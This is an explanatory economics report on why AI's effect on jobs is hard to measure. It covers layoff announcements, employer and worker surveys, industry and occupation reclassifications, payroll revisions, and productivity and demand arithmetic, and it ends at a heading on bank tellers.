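Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI rose almost seventeenfold between October and November. A few large announcements are a more likely explanation than a sudden improvement in AI. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives 16,807 November cuts in consumer products, that industry's highest monthly total since at least 2012, and 15,790 in Ohio, up from 1,380 a year earlier. That month Procter & Gamble, a consumer products company based in Cincinnati, Ohio, said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI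 among its reasons. If most of the Ohio cuts are Procter & Gamble's and Challenger attributed them to AI, one company's multi-year plan accounts for most of the rise.

The same lumpiness makes the low figures hard to interpret. October's figure of 1,265 shows only that few employers announcing cuts that month gave AI as the reason, and employers may still have been replacing people with it.

### Announced cuts and actual layoffs

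Employers lay off far more people than they announce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* (2026) puts layoffs and discharges in May 2026 at 1.8 million. Challenger's total for that month equals about 5 percent of this number, and its count of cuts attributed to AI, the highest it has recorded, equals about 2 percent. AI cuts averaged about 13,000 a month over the first eleven months of the year, which equals about 0.7 percent of monthly layoffs if those stayed near 1.8 million, the Bureau's figure for June as well.

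These percentages give a sense of scale, but they are not the share of layoffs that AI caused. JOLTS counts people whose employers let them go in a given month, for any reason, while Challenger counts planned cuts. According to a guide to economic releases from the exchange operator CME Group (2025), the Challenger figures do not separate cuts due soon from distant ones, or layoffs from attrition. Some of the cuts are early retirements, and 9,819 of those announced from January to May 2026 were voluntary severance or buyouts. An employer may also announce a cut and later drop it.

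A company can meet a large target for job cuts through attrition alone if it has enough time. If 6 percent of its staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will be 22 percent smaller after four years. A company that announced a 20 percent cut and made it this way would appear in Challenger's count in the month of the announcement, but the cut might never appear in the layoff column of JOLTS. The departures would appear there as quits or retirements, spread over four years.

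A month's employment figures also don't show how many job cuts employers announced that month. In October 2026, employers announced 43,994 cuts and payrolls grew by 165,000. In November they announced 75,321, and payrolls fell by 6,000 when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The two November figures are not evidence of a link, because many of the people in that month's announcements were still at work and a fall of 6,000 is well within the payroll survey's sampling error.

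Announced cuts are also a poor guide to net job losses, because they leave out most hiring. Challenger tracks hiring plans, which totaled 678,188 in the first eleven months of 2026, close to the 692,510 announced cuts. But about 72 percent of those plans were for seasonal work, and the total is tiny compared with actual hiring, which JOLTS put at 5.3 million in May alone. Subtracting announced hires from announced cuts would therefore compare small and unrepresentative parts of total hiring and total job losses.

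Some announced cuts only move work from one employer to another. Employers attributed 37,059 cuts between January and May to the loss of a contract. When a caterer or security firm loses a contract, the client often gives the work to a competitor, which then needs staff.

Jobs that employers decide not to fill are the hardest to track. Klarna shrank mostly by not replacing people who left, and a company that does this without publishing a target has nothing to announce. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the human resources executives quoted by SIEPR believe, Challenger's count could stay low while displacement grew.

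### Why employers might blame AI too often

Companies write layoff announcements for investors, employees and customers, and AI is a more flattering reason for a layoff than weak sales or past over-hiring. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said in July that naming AI can win over investors while putting off current and prospective employees. CBS News noted that shares in the sneaker maker Allbirds rose by about 600 percent after it announced a shift from footwear to AI. That was a change of business, not a layoff, so it is only indirect evidence of how investors would treat a company that said it was replacing staff.

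Oxford Economics, a consultancy, argued in January 2026 that some firms were presenting layoffs as good news in this way. Its main evidence was that it saw no general sign of faster growth in output per remaining worker, which should occur if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. This is a good argument against mass displacement, but it cannot show whether the announcements are honest, because the 54,836 cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 were about 0.03 percent of American jobs. Even if AI caused every one of them, the effect on national productivity would be too small to see.

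Employers can also truthfully cite AI when they cut jobs to pay for AI investment, but these cuts are not displacement. Some technology companies say they are doing this, and Andy Challenger said of the April figures that the money for these roles was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the jobs. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts through November, more than any other industry, so such cuts could make up a large part of the total attributed to AI.

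If AI had added to the cuts employers would have made anyway, Challenger's total for all reasons should have risen, other things being equal. It fell by 41 percent from the first eleven months of 2025 to the same months of 2026. Much of the drop reflects the federal government's large cuts in 2025, but the total outside government still fell by roughly a quarter, while the number attributed to AI rose by 160 percent. Employers could have relabeled ordinary cuts as AI cuts, or a stronger economy could have reduced other cuts while real AI cuts grew. The totals cannot show which explanation is right.

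### Why employers might blame AI too rarely

Until the middle of 2025, the more obvious problem was that employers rarely cited AI as a reason for job cuts. In the first half of that year, they attributed about 20,000 cuts to technology, but only 75 of those explicitly to AI. Andy Challenger suspected that some companies were listing AI cuts under "technological update" to avoid press attention.

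Later figures partly support him. Challenger recorded 20,219 cuts under the technology heading and 54,836 under AI over the whole of 2025. Nearly all the technology cuts therefore came before July, and nearly all the AI cuts came after it. From January to May 2026, Challenger recorded only 1,353 cuts under technology and 87,714 under AI, so employers had changed their wording within about a year.

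The change of label exaggerates the growth in AI cuts but does not account for all of it. Cuts under the two headings combined totaled about 20,000 in the first half of 2025, 55,000 in the second half, and 89,000 in the first five months of 2026. The combined total rose more than fourfold, while cuts under the AI heading alone rose more than a thousandfold.

Some employers have a legal or contractual reason to avoid the word "AI". Montefiore's new union contract, for example, would require the hospital to meet with union leaders if its software counts as AI. Andy Challenger expects companies to choose their words more carefully as regulation develops, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track.

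Since March 2025, New York State's WARN form has included a box for employers to tick if technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoff. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that no employer had yet ticked it, although Amazon and Goldman Sachs were among those that had filed notices. Amazon's chief executive had told staff in June 2025 that AI would probably shrink its office workforce, but a company can expect AI to cut jobs later and still lay people off now for other reasons. Over the same period, however, employers across the country publicly attributed tens of thousands of job cuts to AI. Employers may well be more willing to name AI in a press release than on an official form, which carries more legal risk and does nothing for the share price.

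The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would go further. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off or hired because of AI and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it. No existing American count includes the unfilled positions. All of the figures would still depend on employers' own judgment of what AI had caused, and employers reluctant to tick New York's box would have the same reasons to report low figures.

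### Surveys of executives

Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers can promise confidentiality, include companies with nothing to announce, and ask about hiring and positions left unfilled as well as layoffs.

The largest international survey of this kind is *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, who questioned almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Around 70 percent of the firms were using AI. More than 80 percent said it had affected neither their employment nor their productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

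The three forecasts are consistent, since a firm that produces 0.8 percent more with 0.7 percent fewer people has raised output per person by about 1.5 percent. The executives expected to sell somewhat more, but not enough to keep all their workers busy. In a country with 160 million jobs, a 0.7 percent reduction is about 1.1 million jobs, far more than Challenger has recorded under AI. Spread over three years, it would be about 31,000 jobs a month, which employers could cut through ordinary turnover without any layoffs.

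Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed employees, who, unlike the executives, expected AI to increase employment, by 0.5 percent over the same three years. Executives know more about their hiring plans because they make the decisions, but neither group has a record of forecasting AI's effects, and a three-year forecast is mainly evidence of what people intend.

Baslandze and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives and similarly found little sign that AI would reduce total employment in the near term, although larger companies expected some cuts. Large companies are also the ones that make announcements and file notices, so Challenger's count probably draws on the employers most inclined to cut.

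Surveys can also distinguish tasks taken over by AI from jobs lost to it, which layoff announcements rarely do. In an early analysis of the Census Bureau's business survey, Bonney and colleagues (2024) found that firms often used AI for tasks their employees had done before, but few reported reducing employment because of it. A firm can use AI for such tasks without cutting jobs if the employees move to other work.

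Executives are a good source on how their firms made staffing decisions. They can say which tasks AI software took over, whether they canceled a vacancy because of it, and whether they plan to do so again. But like outsiders, they can only guess how many people their firms would have employed without it, and their answers leave out any jobs lost at competitors whose customers their firms have won.

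### Asking workers

Workers can report losses that employers would rather not discuss. Jeffrey Dixon surveyed 1,250 US workers in August 2026, and about 3 percent of them, or about 38 people, said they had lost a job to AI. With a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way.

Three percent of the American labor force of about 170 million would be around 5 million people, more than twenty times the AI cuts that Challenger has recorded since 2023. A large gap is unsurprising because announcements miss so many job losses, but surveys also tend to overstate rare events. If 2 percent of respondents tick a box carelessly, they will make up most of a group that is only 3 percent of the sample.

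Even careful respondents know only part of what happened. A laid-off support agent may have seen the company introduce a chatbot but not known that the company was losing customers. Another may blame the economy when a manager had decided that software could do the work. An applicant who never got an interview usually cannot tell whether the employer hired someone else, ran out of money or stopped filling that kind of post because of AI.

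## Official job counts: reclassified industries, renamed occupations and revisions

Official statisticians use surveys and tax records to count the jobs on payrolls by industry and occupation, so they don't have to rely on anyone's account of why a job ended. But the totals depend on the code given to each workplace and worker. When a workplace's code changes, one industry loses jobs on paper and another gains them, even though everyone is still doing the same work.

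### How a workplace gets its industry code

An establishment's industry code applies to everyone who works there. If the establishment does more than one kind of business, American statisticians usually base the code on the activity that earns the most revenue, according to *Measuring industry employment, 1990–2018*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) article.

A hypothetical company makes thermostats at a single site, where its 60 assembly workers and 40 software engineers all count as manufacturing workers. The company then outsources assembly to a factory in Mexico and begins to earn most of its money from software subscriptions, so statisticians move the site to the software industry. Official counts now show 100 fewer manufacturing jobs, although only 60 people left, and 40 more software industry jobs, held by the same engineers as before.

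Support sites such as head offices, warehouses and laboratories raise a similar problem. Until 1997, US agencies classified them by the industry of the factories or shops they served. Agencies now classify them by what their own staff do. A chemist in a paint maker's laboratory used to count as a manufacturing worker and now counts under scientific research, a service industry.

The Bureau's article compares employment classified by each worksite's own industry with employment classified by the main industry of the firm that owns the worksite. Wholesale employment grew by 14.6 percent between early 1990 and the end of 2018 when classified by worksite, and by 24.5 percent when classified by firm. The firm-based figure is higher because wholesalers had expanded into other lines of business. Total national employment was identical under both methods.

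### The change of system in 1997

In 1997 the agencies began replacing the Standard Industrial Classification, which dated from the 1930s, with the North American Industry Classification System. The new system groups workplaces only by how they work, whereas the old one grouped some by their customers or products. Newspapers moved from manufacturing to services, and restaurants moved out of retail.

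Fort and Klimek (2016), in *The Effects of Industry Classification Changes on US Employment Composition*, measured how the switch from SIC to NAICS industry codes affected job counts. They used a 1997 national business census that coded the same workplaces under both systems. On that evidence, the switch moved about 1.4 million jobs, or 7.6 percent of manufacturing employment, into services. It also moved 8.68 million jobs out of retail, almost 40 percent of the sector's employment.

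The two researchers then used a Census Bureau database that tracks every private nonfarm workplace with employees. The bureau switched this database to the new codes in 2002, so the 2001 and 2002 data use different systems. Fort and Klimek gave every workplace a code from the new system for all years and recalculated the changes.

| Change in employment, 2001 to 2002 | Codes in use at the time | New codes in both years |
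|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −18.8% | −7.9% |
| Wholesale | −17% | +5% |
| Retail | −35.7% | −2.8% |
| Services | +30.8% | −1.2% |

Recoding accounts for more than half of the apparent fall in manufacturing jobs and for the entire apparent boom in services, where employment actually fell. The remaining decline in manufacturing was still severe.

Statistical agencies have converted their published series to account for the change, but imperfectly. The Bureau's series showed manufacturing employment falling by 18 percent from March 2001 to March 2007, whereas Fort and Klimek's codes give 15.4 percent, a difference of over 400,000 jobs. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, so a researcher who did not correct for the recoding could easily attribute some of this difference to Chinese imports.

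Statistical agencies revise the North American Industry Classification System every five years, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adopted the 2022 edition for its state and local series in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. The new edition classifies retailers by what they sell, regardless of whether they sell online, according to BLS's *Reconstruction of CES time series* (2024). It also splits internet publishing and web search, which used to share a code, among eight codes. BLS reconstructed its earlier figures to match, but the Census Bureau doesn't plan to finish moving most of its business programs to the 2022 codes until the end of 2027. Until then, combining data from the two agencies could show a sudden change in internet companies that comes from the codes.

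### Factory workers on a staffing agency's payroll

Agency workers count toward the agency's industry, so someone an agency pays to assemble car seats beside a carmaker's own employees counts in temporary help, a service industry.

Nobody routinely counts the agency workers in factories, so Dey, Houseman and Polivka estimated their number by combining several government surveys, including one that covers the occupations of agency staff. *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Staffing Services* (2012) reports that including these workers would have added 2.3 percent to manufacturing employment in 1989 and 9.2 percent in 2006. Official manufacturing employment fell from about 18.0 million to 14.2 million over those years, or 21 percent. With the agency workers included, it fell from about 18.4 million to 15.5 million, or 16 percent. Roughly a quarter of the official job losses were therefore jobs that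 moved to staffing agencies' payrolls.

The same practice makes productivity look higher, much as refranchising raised McDonald's revenue per employee. In *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Employment Services*, Dey and colleagues (2006) estimated that this outsourcing added half a percentage point a year to measured growth in manufacturing labor productivity, both from 1989 to 2000 and from 2001 to 2004.

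The distortion also changes with the business cycle. In *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Temporary Help Services*, which extends their estimates to 2015, the three economists found that official figures understated productivity growth during the recession that began in 2007 and overstated it in the recovery. Factories cut agency workers sharply in the recession, but the manufacturing count left out those losses and, later, many of the workers who came back.

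Agency staffing can also undermine comparisons between industries that use AI heavily and industries that do not. Agency workers in factories are counted under temporary help, so if AI replaces them, the job losses appear there and not in manufacturing.

### Firms that design goods and no longer make them

Some companies have stopped manufacturing their own products. Dyson, the British vacuum cleaner company, used to design and build its machines in Wiltshire. It then moved all production to contractors in Malaysia and kept several hundred researchers and other staff in Britain. Economists call such a company a factoryless goods producer.

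In *Factoryless Goods Producing Firms*, Bernard and Fort (2015) used the 2007 wholesale census to look for these companies among American wholesalers. A firm qualified if it had no US factory, did its own design or engineering, and controlled production directly or through contract manufacturers. About 13,500 firms qualified, 12 percent of those the researchers could classify, and they employed 672,000 people. Counting them as manufacturers would have raised that year's manufacturing employment by about 5 percent without adding any production jobs.

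Many of these firms used to run factories. Those that already existed in 1992 employed an average of 9.4 factory workers each that year, compared with 1.5 at other wholesalers. There were 4,900 such firms, so they had about 46,000 factory jobs in total. By definition, none of those jobs remained in 2007, because the category excludes any firm that still had a US factory. That is small compared with the roughly 3 million manufacturing jobs the country lost in those years. The 46,000 leaves out firms that closed before 2007 and firms outside wholesale, so the true figure is higher, but nobody has shown that it is high enough to explain much of the decline.

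In 2010 a federal classification committee recommended moving factoryless firms into manufacturing, which would have brought in better data on what they buy and sell. According to a scholarly account quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Manufacturing Data* (2024), manufacturers' lobbyists strongly opposed the plan and the government dropped it. The Precision Machined Products Association, which represented some of the opponents, argued in *Withdrawing proposal for a Factoryless Goods Producer Classification in NAICS 2017* that a company without production is really a wholesaler. That argument fits a system based on the work people do, but official statistics put engineers at a factoryless firm and engineers at a manufacturer's plant in different sectors, even though they may do exactly the same work.

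### Breaks in a series

A recoding can also bring people into a count that had excluded them. Many Americans who work as carers in the homes of elderly or disabled people used to appear in unemployment-insurance records as employees of private households, which the monthly payroll survey does not cover. Officials then recoded them as workers in services for the elderly and disabled, which the survey does cover. The Bureau added 466,000 jobs to the payroll count for this reason in its 2013 benchmark, the yearly correction of the survey. The benchmark raised the published total by 347,000, but without the recoding it would have lowered the total by 119,000 because the survey had overestimated employment.

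The Bureau rebuilt the history of the home-care series so that it would not jump. It rebuilt the series again in the 2015 benchmark using better information for California, which lowered the total by 27,000. A researcher who saved the old series in 2012 and later added new months would still see a sudden increase in hiring that never happened.

The BLS article on its 2024 benchmark (BLS 2025) lists several later recodings that affected industries closer to AI. In the 2018 benchmark, the Bureau moved about 336,000 jobs out of wholesale agents and brokers into other industries. It moved about 68,000 jobs from online retail to company head offices in 2022, and about 50,000 from computer manufacturing to head offices in 2024. If the Bureau had not rebuilt the histories, the last change would have looked like a loss of about 50,000 jobs at computer makers during the AI boom.

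State figures can change even more. *Recent Industry Reclassifications Have Major Impact on Analysis*, a 2014 post by the economics consultancy Chmura, describes a recoding that cut the job count in one small branch of insurance by more than 98 percent in each of Connecticut, Nevada and Virginia. In Virginia, 88 percent of the affected jobs had moved to the code for property and casualty insurers. If this had happened in 2024, readers could easily have mistaken the drop for AI replacing claims staff.

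### The yearly revisions

The payroll survey is based on a sample, and its errors build up from month to month. Once a year the Bureau compares the survey's March estimate with a nearly complete count of jobs, drawn mainly from unemployment-insurance records, and resets the estimate to that count. The difference is called the benchmark revision. The table gives recent revisions for the whole economy and for the information sector, which covers software publishing, film, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are preliminary and come from the Bureau's announcements of September 2025 and August 2026.

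| March | All nonfarm jobs | Information sector | Information, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +506,000 | +80,000 | +2.7 |
| 2023 | −187,000 | −36,000 | −1.2 |
| 2024 | −598,000 | −63,000 | −2.1 |
| 2025 | −911,000 | −67,000 | −2.3 |
| 2026 | −79,000 | +87,000 | +3.0 |

The September 2025 revision attracted wide attention because of its size, though the final figure in BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) was slightly smaller, at −862,000. The revision measures a counting error, not jobs lost to AI, even though the steepest percentage cut was in the information sector, where many people expected AI to take jobs first. The Bureau's early research pointed to two likely causes. Businesses had reported more employees to the survey than to the insurance system, and those that did not answer the survey had fewer employees than those that did. The corrected series does show a weaker information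 sector, which is equally consistent with AI taking jobs and with other causes of weak hiring.

A year later the error went the other way. BLS (2026) first reported that the information sector had lost 76,000 jobs, or 2.7 percent, between March 2025 and March 2026. The preliminary revision in August added 87,000 jobs to the March 2026 figure, enough to erase the decline. The comparison is approximate because the first figure is seasonally adjusted and the revision is not. The revision is larger than the number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI in all of 2025. The Bureau will not include it in the monthly figures until February 2027, so the published series still shows a decline that probably did not happen.

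Revised figures are also a poor guide to timing. The Bureau assumes that the error grew steadily and spreads the correction evenly between one March and the next. If the survey had missed a loss of 60,000 jobs in a single month, the revised series would show an extra 5,000 lost jobs in each of twelve months. It could not then show whether employment fell just after the release of a new AI model.

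### Programmers, developers and project managers

Occupational codes describe what people do, so they should be a better guide to automation than industry codes. The difficulty is that someone has to turn a job title or a short description into a code. In the government's household surveys, people describe their work in their own words, and coders match the answers to a list of occupations. The 2018 list had 570 occupations, according to the Census Bureau's *Recent Changes in the Census Industry and Occupation Classification Systems*.

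People most often cite computer programmers as evidence of AI displacement. In March 2025 the Washington Post reported, from Bureau data, that the number of programmers had fallen by 27.5 percent in two years, while the number of software developers had fallen by 0.3 percent. In the official classification, a programmer mainly writes and tests code from others' specifications, while a developer also works out what users need and designs the software. This distinction is hard to apply to real jobs. People who used to report their job as "programmer" and now report "software engineer" will probably be reclassified as developers, as will people whose employers change their title but not their work.

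Because there are far fewer programmers than developers, moving workers from one occupation to the other changes the programmer count by a much larger percentage. The occupational wage survey counted about 120,000 programmers and 1.66 million developers in May 2023. If 30,000 programmers were reclassified as developers without any change in their work, the number of programmers would fall by 25 percent and the number of developers would rise by 1.8 percent. The fall in programmers would make headlines, while the rise in developers would be hard to distinguish from a year's ordinary growth.

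Job losses to AI could produce much the same figures as reclassification. Writing code from someone else's specifications is one of the things AI does best, so programmers are likely to be among the first to lose work. If 30,000 of them lost their jobs to AI, the programmer count would also fall by 25 percent, and the developer count would stay level. Reclassifying them as developers would raise the developer count by only 1.8 percent, a difference that other changes in hiring could easily hide. The number of programmers had also been falling since the early 2000s, long before ChatGPT, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

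New categories can create growth in the same way. The 2018 edition of the classification added "project management specialists". Before that, coders put these people under other headings, such as a catch-all for business specialists. In January 2026, *The Economist* published figures showing that the new category grew by about 30 percent from 2022 to 2025, in an article arguing that AI would not eliminate office jobs. The much larger group that contains it, business and financial operations, grew by less than 10 percent. Some of the extra growth may be real, but some probably came from people who had done similar work under other titles.

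Estimates for small occupations are also subject to sampling noise. The same article reported that paralegal employment grew by 21 percent over three years, based on six-month averages from the household survey, while the Bureau's annual figures showed a fall of 2.6 percent. These figures could be used to support opposite conclusions about whether AI is replacing legal staff.

Even random coding errors can create false job changes in the records, as when a coder puts a worker in the wrong category one year and the right one the next. Dvorkin (2021), in *International trade and labor reallocation*, found that such errors bias estimates of how trade affects employment, because those estimates depend on how often workers appear to move between sectors. A study of how workers leave occupations that use AI would have the same weakness.

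### Why the occupational wage survey is not a yearly series

The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey, which BLS runs, gives the most detailed count of American occupations. It asks employers how many people they have in each occupation and what they pay them. To cover hundreds of occupations in every area, the Bureau pools responses from three years, and each annual release replaces only the oldest third. If the three years had equal weight, the estimate for year *t* would be roughly

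estimate = (*x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ₋₂) / 3

where *x* is what employers reported in each year. The change from one release to the next is then (*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₃) / 3, a third of the change over three years.

Suppose AI cuts the number of bookkeepers in an industry from 100,000 to 70,000 during 2024 and nothing else changes. The survey would show about 90,000 in 2024, 80,000 in 2025 and 70,000 in 2026. A reader would see a steady three-year decline and might expect it to continue, even though all the losses happened in 2024.

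The Bureau scales the pooled responses to each industry's current employment, so the survey reflects the growth or decline of whole industries fairly promptly. It is slower to show changes in the mix of occupations within an industry, which is where the effect of AI on bookkeepers or programmers would appear.

The survey's occupational categories have also changed. Starting with the May 2017 estimates, the Bureau merged 21 detailed occupations into 10 groups, as it announced in *Upcoming occupational and industry aggregations*, ending those 21 series. In 2019 and 2020 it published developers and software testers as one group, then separated them in 2021. Comparing the combined figure for 2020 with the developer figure for 2021 therefore shows a drop because the later figure excludes testers.

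Comparing releases three years apart avoids the overlap. The May 2022 release uses responses from November 2019 to May 2022, and the May 2025 release, on the same schedule, uses responses from November 2022 to May 2025. The two samples fall before and after the launch of ChatGPT, but they allow only one comparison, and the earlier sample includes the worst of the pandemic.

### Repairing a broken series

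The cleanest way to correct for reclassification is to recode every year's data to one fixed classification, as Fort and Klimek did. This requires confidential records for individual workplaces, which few researchers can use. A fixed list also becomes outdated. The industry system that the agencies replaced in 1997 dated from the 1930s, before mobile phone or internet companies existed, and its later revisions never caught up with the growth of services. A researcher who kept using today's list of occupations would have no category for a job that AI creates next year, and so would record losses in old occupations more reliably than gains in new ones.

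Researchers without such access can use a crosswalk, a table that shows how each old code divides among new ones. If 70 percent of an old industry's jobs went to new industry A in the year of the change and 30 percent went to B, a researcher can assign 70 percent of the old industry's jobs in earlier years to A. But if the true share ten years earlier was 90 percent and the industry had 1,000 jobs then, this method will assign 700 jobs to A instead of 900, and A will seem to have grown more than it did. The shares may also vary between regions and between small and large firms. Divided codes are common. In the 1997 change, 321 of 891 old industries mapped to more than one new one.

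Fort and Klimek reduced this problem by using each workplace's own later code if it survived long enough to have one. For many workplaces that had closed, they had to assign a code at random, with odds based on workplaces of similar size. These random codes are reasonable on average but unreliable for any one workplace or small area, and they can change each time someone rebuilds the data. Some researchers avoid the difficulty by dropping every industry that crossed a sector boundary. Their remaining figures are consistent but exclude the industries where technology may have changed the work most.

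Merging categories takes less work and needs no special data. If programmers and developers are counted as one group, retitling one as the other doesn't change the total. But a real loss of 30,000 programmers is only a 1.7 percent fall in a group of 1.78 million, which is easy to miss. Merging therefore works better for studying software workers as a whole than for studying entry-level coding. It also fails when an employer gives a developer a title outside the merged group, such as data scientist or product manager.

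Following the same establishments over time shows whether a fall in an industry's job count comes from workplaces that shrank or workplaces that changed code. In the thermostat company, it would show 60 people leaving and 40 staying. Keeping only each workplace's first code would hide real changes of business, so a researcher needs to record both the old code and the new one. Tracking only workplaces that existed throughout leaves out those that opened or closed, and the growth of computing showed how much new firms can matter. Including them means deciding whether a new workplace is a new business or an old one with a new tax number. Most of these records also contain no occupations, so they can show that an insurance office lost 30 people but not whether they were claims clerks, managers or cleaners.

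## Industry job losses: demand, prices and productivity

Even when every workplace keeps its code, an industry's job count can fall because customers buy less or because each worker produces more. Economists separate the two with output per worker, also called labor productivity. Employment equals output divided by output per worker. Taking logarithms turns that division into a subtraction, and a small change in a logarithm is close to a percentage change, so

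growth in employment ≈ growth in output − growth in output per worker

Suppose an industry has 100,000 workers who each make 1,000 chairs a year. The table gives three ways the next five years could go.

| | Chairs made | Chairs per worker | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 million | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Customers buy fewer chairs | 90 million | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| Machines do more of the work, sales stay level | 100 million | 1,111 | 90,000 |
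| Machines do more of the work, sales grow | 130 million | 1,200 | 108,333 |

Weak demand and automation each cost the industry 10 percent of its jobs, and the job count alone can't tell them apart. In the last row the industry adds about 8,000 jobs although machines have taken over a good deal of the work. At the old pace, 130 million chairs would have needed 130,000 workers, about 22,000 more than the industry employs. (For changes this large the subtraction is only rough. In the third row it gives a fall of 11 percent.)

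Whether the machines caused the loss of those 22,000 jobs depends on why people bought more chairs. If they were furnishing new homes and would have bought 130 million chairs anyway, the industry would have employed 22,000 more workers without the machines. If they bought more chairs only because machines made them cheaper, the industry would have stayed at 100,000 workers without the machines, and automation added 8,000 jobs. The formula gives the same figures in both cases because it treats output and productivity as separate, even though one may affect the other.

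The national figures are ambiguous in the same way. In the second quarter of 2026, output in American nonfarm businesses rose by 1.7 percent and hours worked by 0.3 percent, so output per hour rose by 1.4 percent. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site, suggests that the increase could reflect efficiency gains, better allocation of workers or early effects of AI. The data cannot distinguish among these explanations, because productivity growth here is only output growth minus growth in hours.

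### When output per worker is a poor guide to automation

Between 2000 and 2007, American manufacturing lost 3.4 million jobs, a fifth of its workforce. Yet since 1979 its inflation-adjusted output had grown almost as fast as output in the rest of the private sector. By the formula, higher productivity therefore accounted for nearly all of the decline in manufacturing's share of jobs, and many economists interpreted that productivity growth as automation.

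*Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (Houseman 2018) tests whether productivity growth explains the loss of factory jobs. From 1977 to 2016, manufacturing employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than private employment as a whole. Faster productivity growth accounted for 85 percent of the gap and slower output growth for 15 percent. Without computers and electronics, which make up about 13 percent of manufacturing's value, productivity's share fell to 39 percent.

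One small industry has this much influence because of how statisticians adjust for quality. If buyers will pay 15 percent more for this year's computer than for last year's, statisticians count 100 new ones as 115 old ones. Measured this way, the computer industry's output grew 19,257 percent from 1977 to 2016, while output in the rest of manufacturing grew 45 percent.

Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 1,000 computers a year. It loses customers, lays off 10 people and makes 900 computers the next year, each 15 percent better. Measured output rises to the equivalent of 1,035 of the old computers, and output per worker rises by 15 percent. The formula attributes the whole job loss to productivity, although each worker still assembles 10 computers a year and the layoffs happened because sales fell.

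Houseman thinks statisticians are right to adjust for quality and objects only to treating the result as automation. She criticizes a 2017 Ball State University report that attributed 3.9 million unfilled jobs in computers and electronics between 2000 and 2010 to productivity, more than five times the number of jobs the industry lost. Cars raise a similar problem. From 2000 to 2007, the number of vehicles made in the United States fell by nearly 5 percent a year, while the industry's measured output grew by about 3.5 percent a year.

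Outsourcing distorts the measure too. Suppose a manufacturer sells a product for $100 and spends $40 on American parts, which leaves $60 of value added. It then switches to identical parts from abroad that cost $30. Price indexes generally miss savings from a change of supplier, so statisticians interpret the lower spending as the purchase of fewer parts. The manufacturer's measured value added rises to $70, and its measured output per worker rises by 17 percent, even though the same people are doing the same work.

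A company can also send its most labor-intensive work abroad, which raises the average output of its remaining workers. Houseman describes a study of the furniture industry in which a large plant, classified as a maker of wood furniture, turned out to import all of its wood furniture from China. An analyst who saw only the industry's totals could easily have mistaken the offshoring for mechanization.

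Houseman's recalculation removes the main statistical support for the claim that automation caused the loss of factory jobs, but it does not show that automation had little effect. Even with the computer industry excluded, productivity accounts for 39 percent of the gap, and the 61 percent due to slow output growth could reflect imports, weak demand or lost exports.

### How much more people buy when prices fall

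In *AI and Jobs: The Role of Demand* (2018), the economist James Bessen worked out how strongly customers must respond to lower prices before automation raises an industry's employment. Suppose each textile worker makes *A* yards of cloth and earns a wage *w*. If competition pushes the price *p* of a yard down to its labor cost, then *p* = *w*/*A*. Customers buy *D*(*p*) yards, so the industry needs *L* = *D*(*p*)/*A* workers.

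When output per worker rises by 1 percent, each yard takes about 1 percent less labor and costs about 1 percent less. Sales rise by *ε* percent, where *ε* is the price elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage increase in sales for each 1 percent fall in price. Therefore

growth in employment ≈ (*ε* − 1) × growth in output per worker

Employment grows if the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose productivity doubles and the price halves. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy four times as much cloth and the industry needs twice as many workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 41 percent more, and employment falls by 29 percent.

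Bessen argues that demand becomes less elastic as a product gets cheaper, and his estimates for three American industries show this decline. When cloth was expensive, many people owned few clothes, so a price cut brought in buyers who had gone without, and others began to use cloth for curtains. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further price cuts increased sales only a little.

| | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
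|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so mills hired far more people. Later, productivity kept growing, but sales barely rose in response. The number of production workers fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011 in broadwoven textiles, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steel.

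Bessen's model tracks employment in all three industries closely over long periods, although actual jobs fall below its predictions in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982, when imports grew. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because Bessen used actual figures for productivity, population and imports, and smooth curves usually fit data that trend for a century. The model also assumes that companies pass their savings on to customers. If they keep the savings as profit, prices do not fall and sales do not rise.

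The formula works only while people still do part of the work. If a machine makes the whole product, extra sales create no extra jobs. Bessen found that of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only elevator operators had disappeared largely because of automation by 2010. This supports his view that automation is usually partial. But he expected that to hold for AI only over the next 10 or 20 years, and AI systems can do many more tasks now than they could in 2018.

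### Bank tellers and cash machines

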